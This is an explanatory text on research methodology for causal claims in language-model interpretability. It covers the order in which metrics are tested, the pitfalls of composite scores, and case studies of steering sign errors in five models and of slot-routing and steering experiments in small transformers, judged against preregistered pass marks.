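Metrics for a causal claim about a representation suit a fixed order of testing. An edit's effect on the verb can test the claim only if the edit changed the represented grammatical number, so the manipulation check for that change comes first. Running this check on calibration data keeps the held-out sentences unused if it fails. The researcher can still measure the effect on the verb after a failed check to look for bypass paths, but that result is exploratory.

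Combining all the metrics into one *composite* score leaves only one test, so it also avoids the correction. But a composite can hide a failed part. Suppose an edit scores 0.95 for completeness, 0.95 for flipping verbs and 0.20 for leaving other properties alone. The average is 0.70, which might well pass. A harmonic mean, like the reliability score for probes, falls to 0.42 but doesn't show which part was low. The FDA warns that a drug can improve a composite while making its most serious component worse, and asks for separate results on each component. In a trial of losartan for diabetic kidney disease, 52% of the first events in the composite were doublings in the level of a substance in the blood, and 29% were deaths.

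All of these error rates concern chance, so no correction for multiple metrics replaces a control for output bias.

### Wrong signs in five models

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, November 2026) shows how much the choice of primary metric can matter. Agarwal et al. asked whether finding where a model decides on a plus or minus sign also reveals where an edit can change it. They examined mathematical solutions in which a model writes one wrong sign and does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In one of these solutions, Qwen-2.5-72B gave 323 instead of 83 for the determinant of a matrix.

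They tested five models on two tasks, 4×4 determinants and integration by parts. They collected 3,253 solutions, some with a wrong sign and some with a correct sign at a comparable place. They used 1,000 to choose the layers, the direction and the pass marks, and kept the other 2,253 for the causal tests. In each test they replayed the model's own solution up to the sign and measured the *sign lead*, the logit of the sign the model had written minus the logit of the other sign.

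To locate the decision, they used the logit lens to find the layer where the lead was largest. This layer was in the last quarter of the network for 70% to 100% of errors with a final lead of at least 2 logits, depending on the model and task.

The direction for the edit came from the final matrix. They subtracted its row for the plus token from its row for the minus token, adjusted the result for the last rescaling step and set its length to 1. With d̂ as this direction, the edit at two late layers was

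h̃ = h − α (h·d̂) d̂

At α = 3 the component along d̂ ends up reversed and twice as large. An error counted as flipped if the sign lead crossed zero. These are the held-out results at α = 3 for errors in which the model had written a minus:

| Model | Determinant errors decided late | Determinants: change in lead | Determinants: flipped | Integration: change in lead | Integration: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
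| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | −5.37 | 17 of 41 (41%) | −3.96 | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | −1.00 | 39 of 114 (34%) | −6.05 | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | −8.96 | 5 of 122 (4%) | −15.11 | 3 of 68 (4%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | −4.52 | 42 of 121 (35%) | −20.72 | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | −8.14 | 6 of 25 (24%) | −7.20 | 10 of 25 (40%) |

(The column for late decisions combines the discovery and held-out data.)

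On the determinant task, the edit moved Phi's sign lead about nine times as far as Mistral's, but it flipped 4% of Phi's errors, compared with 34% of Mistral's. If the primary metric had been the change in lead, Phi would have been the most steerable of the five models on that task. Measured by the share of errors flipped, it was the least steerable on both tasks.

The difference comes mainly from how large the wrong sign's lead was before the edit. In the discovery data, Phi's median lead on determinant errors was 17.8 logits, or odds of more than 50 million to 1 in favour of the wrong sign. Removing 9 logits still leaves odds of over 6,000 to 1. Mistral's median leads were between 0.5 and 3 logits, so a small push was often enough to flip the sign. A stronger edit could flip Phi's signs too. With α = 12 at the last layer alone, 29 of 40 integration errors flipped, but the average push was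 larger than any starting lead in the group.

A random direction of matching size flipped 1 of 923 cases, so general disturbance does not explain the effects. The edit being tested, when applied to Llama's correct determinant solutions, broke 131 of 138 minus signs and none of 72 plus signs. It therefore pushes against minus signs whether they are right or wrong, rather than repairing errors. Nine of Llama's 42 determinant flips were harmful. Mistral's edit was less specific and broke 42 of 53 correct plus signs.

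These controls don't rule out that the edit changes the output directly. Like HDMI at the last layer, the edit acts along the direction that separates the two logits, so a random direction is too weak a comparison. The results are good evidence that the edit controls the sign token, but they don't show that later layers use a representation of the sign.

"Localized" also refers only to depth here. Phi decides late and is the best localized of the five models in that sense, but Agarwal and colleagues found that about fifteen layers contribute to its sign and that the two they steered supply only 19% of the positive MLP contribution on determinants. When they removed the direction from all the targeted layers at once on held-out determinant errors, Phi's lead fell by 0.19, compared with an average of 2.70 when they removed it from random sets of five layers. The targeted layers therefore have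 no special causal role, and a method that located decisions by removing layers might not have called Phi localized.

Both the lead and the flips are measured at one token of a fixed text. A small test with free generation gave results consistent with both, but at high strengths the models often finished without a readable answer, so the effect on final answers remains mostly untested.

### How the 29 checks scored

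Agarwal and colleagues committed six predictions about each model, with pass marks, to a code repository before seeing that model's held-out results. They withdrew one of the 30 pass marks before measuring anything. Of the remaining 29 predictions, 23 passed.

Four of the six failures were for Gemma, partly because the layers fixed in advance were not the best ones. The paper kept those layers for scoring and accepted the failures. However, its appendices conflict on how the layers behind Gemma's flip rates in the table were chosen. One lists them as frozen before the held-out data was used, while another describes them as identified from that data. It seems safer to treat those rates as exploratory.

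The total of 23 is hard to interpret because no rule specified how many passes would count as confirmation. The pass marks also differed between models, and Llama's steering prediction was exploratory. Three of Phi's six passes were predictions that an intervention would have almost no effect. These are the most informative, because one sound counterexample refutes the claim that localization always implies steerability. Phi is such a counterexample if a late decision counts as localization. A plan with one primary metric would have made the held-out flip rate primary and the other predictions secondary.

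### A calculation that produced significance from nothing

Fixing pass marks in advance doesn't help if the calculation behind them is wrong. In *Causal Structure Is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled*, Xun (2026) reports that a leaky data-aggregation step earlier in the project had produced significant results when there was no real effect. Xun replaced that step with a permutation test, which compares the result with those from randomly shuffled labels. Xun also added a rule that no other result could count unless control models showed no effect, with a z-score between −2 and 2.

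The project concerned small transformers with a built-in library of slots, each reserved for one type of evidence. Xun trained some of them with evidence-type labels and tested whether the models sent each question to slots of the matching type. In the larger, 125-million-parameter version, three labelled models had z-scores of 5.62 to 7.75. But one control, trained without labels, scored 2.38, so Xun suspended the claim.

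Shuffled labels and an untrained model gave scores within the limit, which suggested that the calculation now worked. A second run of the same kind of control scored 3.89, so these models did have some of the structure without labels. Xun then tested whether the labelled models showed more of the effect than the controls, rather than whether they showed it at all. All six comparisons had to reach 3. Five did and one reached 2.68, so the claim failed again.

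The protocol allowed one larger replication, which used new models and four times as many questions. It met all nine requirements, with comparisons between 5.02 and 7.87. Xun fixed the new thresholds before collecting the replication data, which reduces the usual concern about changing a test after it fails. The pass still depended on which controls the plan had named. Against another control model that the rule did not cover, one of three comparisons reached only 2.21.

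Passing also didn't mean that the models used the structure to answer. In 150 edits for each of three models, changing the contents of the slots moved the numerical answer by at most 0.0000034.

In *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), Xun applied the same discipline to steering. A small transformer answered questions about cause and effect, and on some new examples it followed a misleading correlation. Copying activations at certain layers from runs without that influence restored 89% of the missing change in its answers. This figure covers only 48 of the 608 examples Xun screened, partly because the score requires examples where removing the evidence changes the answer. Adding a steering vector at the same place reduced the model's measured bias from 0.382 to 0.264, and stronger steering worked better. The steering still failed because the pass mark was 0.08, though the reduction might have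 been taken for a success if that mark had not been fixed in advance.

### When the metrics disagree

The table gives the strongest claim that each pattern of results supports, assuming that the researcher set the pass marks in advance.

| Result | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| Activations move, log-probabilities do not | The edit changes what the probe reads. If a positive control worked and the interval excludes effects that matter, the model makes little use of this representation here |
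| Log-probabilities move, text does not | The representation contributes to the model's preference, but this edit does not control the answer |
| Text moves, but the manipulation check fails | The edit controls the text. The claim about the representation is untested |
| Everything moves, but so does the control | Edits of this size at this place change the output |
| Everything moves and the controls do not | The model uses the representation on the inputs tested, though perhaps not only this one |

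When an edit changes the activations but not the output, the researcher first has to rule out other causes of the null result. Xun's slots are an unusually clear case. Overwriting the slots' contents certainly changed them, and the answers stayed the same to five decimal places. With an ordinary probe, the researcher can seldom be so sure that the edit reached the information a model might use.

Phi shows the second pattern at a single token, where a large change in the sign lead seldom changed the sign. The claim in the table would still be too strong for Phi, because it requires evidence that the shift went through a representation. An edit built from the final matrix supports only the claim that the edit changed the logits. Changing the decoding method until the text changes would not strengthen the conclusion unless the plan had already specified that method.

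If the manipulation check fails but the text still changes, the probe may be faulty, or the edit may have affected the text through a bypass path. To find out which, the researcher needs a better probe, validated on unedited activations, and then a new test on fresh data.

A result that looks successful by itself can fail when compared with the control. Suppose the edit along v raises the logit difference by 2.0 and a tense direction of the same size raises it by 1.7. The effect of 2.0 is well above the margin of 0.8, but the primary metric is the difference between the two effects, which is 0.3. If the interval around that difference lies below 0.8, the claim fails, even if the probe responded only to v and every generated verb became plural.

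Several of these patterns can occur together, for instance when the text doesn't change and the control moves the log-probabilities as much as the edit did. The results then support only the weakest of the claims that apply. A secondary metric can explain why the primary one failed, as Phi's starting leads explain its low flip rate, but the primary result still counts as a failure.
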